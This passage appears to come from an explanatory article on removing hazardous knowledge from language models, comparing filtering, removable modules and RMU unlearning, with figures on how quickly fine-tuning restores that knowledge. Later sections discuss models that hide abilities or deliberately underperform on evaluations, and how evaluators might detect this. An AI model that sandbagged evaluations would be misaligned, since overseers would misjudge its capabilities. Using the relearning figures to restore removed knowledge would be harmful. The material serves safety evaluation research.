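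The standard of success may be part of the reason. Rathi and Radford counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical papers from the database PubMed as well as an unfiltered model that had no extra training on such papers. A filtered model could close much of the gap with the unfiltered model just by learning how medical papers are written. In a similar experiment from November 2026, a filtered model with about a billion parameters reached this standard after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, which is far too little to teach much medicine. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the models had already learned the style because they had trained on Wikipedia throughout, and recovery took tens of millions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models with questions.

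A model that is generally weaker will also relearn more slowly, and Shilov and colleagues' method left their model slightly worse at other subjects. To check how much this mattered, they also retrained versions of the filtered models from earlier in training that were equally weak. In the later stages, the model with deleted parameters learned at about the same pace as the earlier version of the model trained without biology articles. Missing knowledge and weaker general ability are therefore enough to explain its slowness at that point.

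Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, adding a separate removable module for each subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. They then removed a module and retrained the model on 512 passages about its subject, or about half a million tokens. The model recovered about as little of the knowledge as one pretrained on filtered data, and less than an unlearned one. They expect that much more data would produce partial recovery, even in filtered models. Their test therefore represents an attacker with limited means, and half a million tokens is less than 1% of what Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed.

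### Removing knowledge from a finished model

The methods that worked best require developers to train a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge into removable parameters after pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They added new experts, trained the model to use them for dangerous subjects, and then deleted them. Some of the knowledge remained elsewhere, so they then applied RMU to the rest of the model.

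In their main result, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 treated only with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3% on questions about dangerous biology after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, with life-science material removed. The original model scored 83.2%. With the new method, the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, the researchers had put the extra experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb much of whatever training revived. Someone who downloads a model without the experts can't put them back. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models directly, without the experts.

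| Model | Original score | Experts deleted | Experts deleted, then RMU | After direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% |

In the first two models, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. The simplest explanation is that deleting the experts permanently removed some of the knowledge, while RMU only hid the rest. An evaluator who saw only the 32.4% would have concluded that Qwen3.5 knew almost nothing about the subject, since guessing would give 25%. Someone shown only the rise to 42.8% might have thought the test confirmed this.

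### Slower than ignorance

Developers can also make a model learn a subject more slowly than if it had never studied it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), whose paper *DETER* is the source of the 100,000-token result above, pretrained models on text from which they had removed the documents with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step that adjusted the parameters to make some of the removed documents less probable. They then counted the tokens of PubMed text that each model needed to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text, using the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest for each model.

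| Treatment of the billion-parameter model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing medical documents, then RMU after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Hiding medical words throughout pretraining | 0.23 million |
| Removing medical documents, with reverse steps during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The reverse steps made relearning about 20 times slower than filtering alone, though only about three times slower in the smallest model, which has 113 million parameters. The reverse steps may have slowed relearning partly by removing medical information that the filter had missed. But hiding medical words also removes information that a document filter misses, and it made relearning only about two times slower. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the models contain less medical knowledge or merely organize it differently.

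They also found that reverse steps slow relearning in a small model trained on the medical documents in the ordinary way. They suggest that a larger model trained the same way might have room to keep its medical knowledge despite the reverse steps. Such a model could relearn slowly and still know the subject, so an evaluator has to know how developers trained a model before interpreting its slowness.

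The starting score is no better a guide to whether the knowledge is absent. Changing how the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) kept its records made a small model's initial loss on medical text rise by about 11 instead of 0.5. Yet both versions needed about the same amount of retraining, because almost all the extra loss disappeared within a few steps. Even the slowest model in the main experiment caught up after training on text equal to only 0.01% of its pretraining data.

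### What an evaluator can argue from failure

In the most practical argument, which Redwood Research suggests, a team of testers stands in for the attackers the developer is worried about. If 100 full-time contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone attacker with less skill and time probably can't either. This argument works even if the model has the knowledge, but the testers must be at least as capable as the attackers and use methods at least as good. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve. But once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't take them back, and no team can stand in for every researcher who may work on them later.

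An attacker needs good training data as well as computing power. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and they write that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The dataset and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

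A claim about the model itself needs stronger support. According to Redwood Research, an evaluator who fine-tunes a model and then tests it has to defend three assumptions. First, any underperformance on the test must also occur during training, or training can't correct it. For example, an evaluator might train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training may not correct the underperformance.

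The second assumption is that training rewards the model for doing better. It may not if the human examples are worse than what the model can already do, or if graders can't recognize its best work. The third is that penalizing underperformance in training is enough to correct it. This can fail if there are too few examples or if the ability is hard to train directly. For example, a model that learned to adapt during tasks lasting days might also be able to adapt over a month, even though nobody knows how to train it on tasks that long.

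Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect training to work quickly when a model does well in one situation and badly in a similar one. If little information distinguishes the two situations, a few examples might be enough to make the model treat them alike. This conjecture needs testing, which researchers can do with models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden, preferably in several different ways. But abilities hidden on purpose may be unusually easy to bring out. Researchers can also hide only abilities they have already seen a model use, so these tests can't cover an ability that nobody has brought out.

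For the metallurgy model, the evaluators could train a copy on reviewers' letters until it predicted their preferences, then train it to stop showing that it could, and run the same learning test on it. If the copy learned quickly while the original was as slow as its twin, that would be good evidence that the original lacked such information. If the copy was slow too, the test wouldn't be sensitive enough, and the original's slowness would be very little evidence that it lacked the information.
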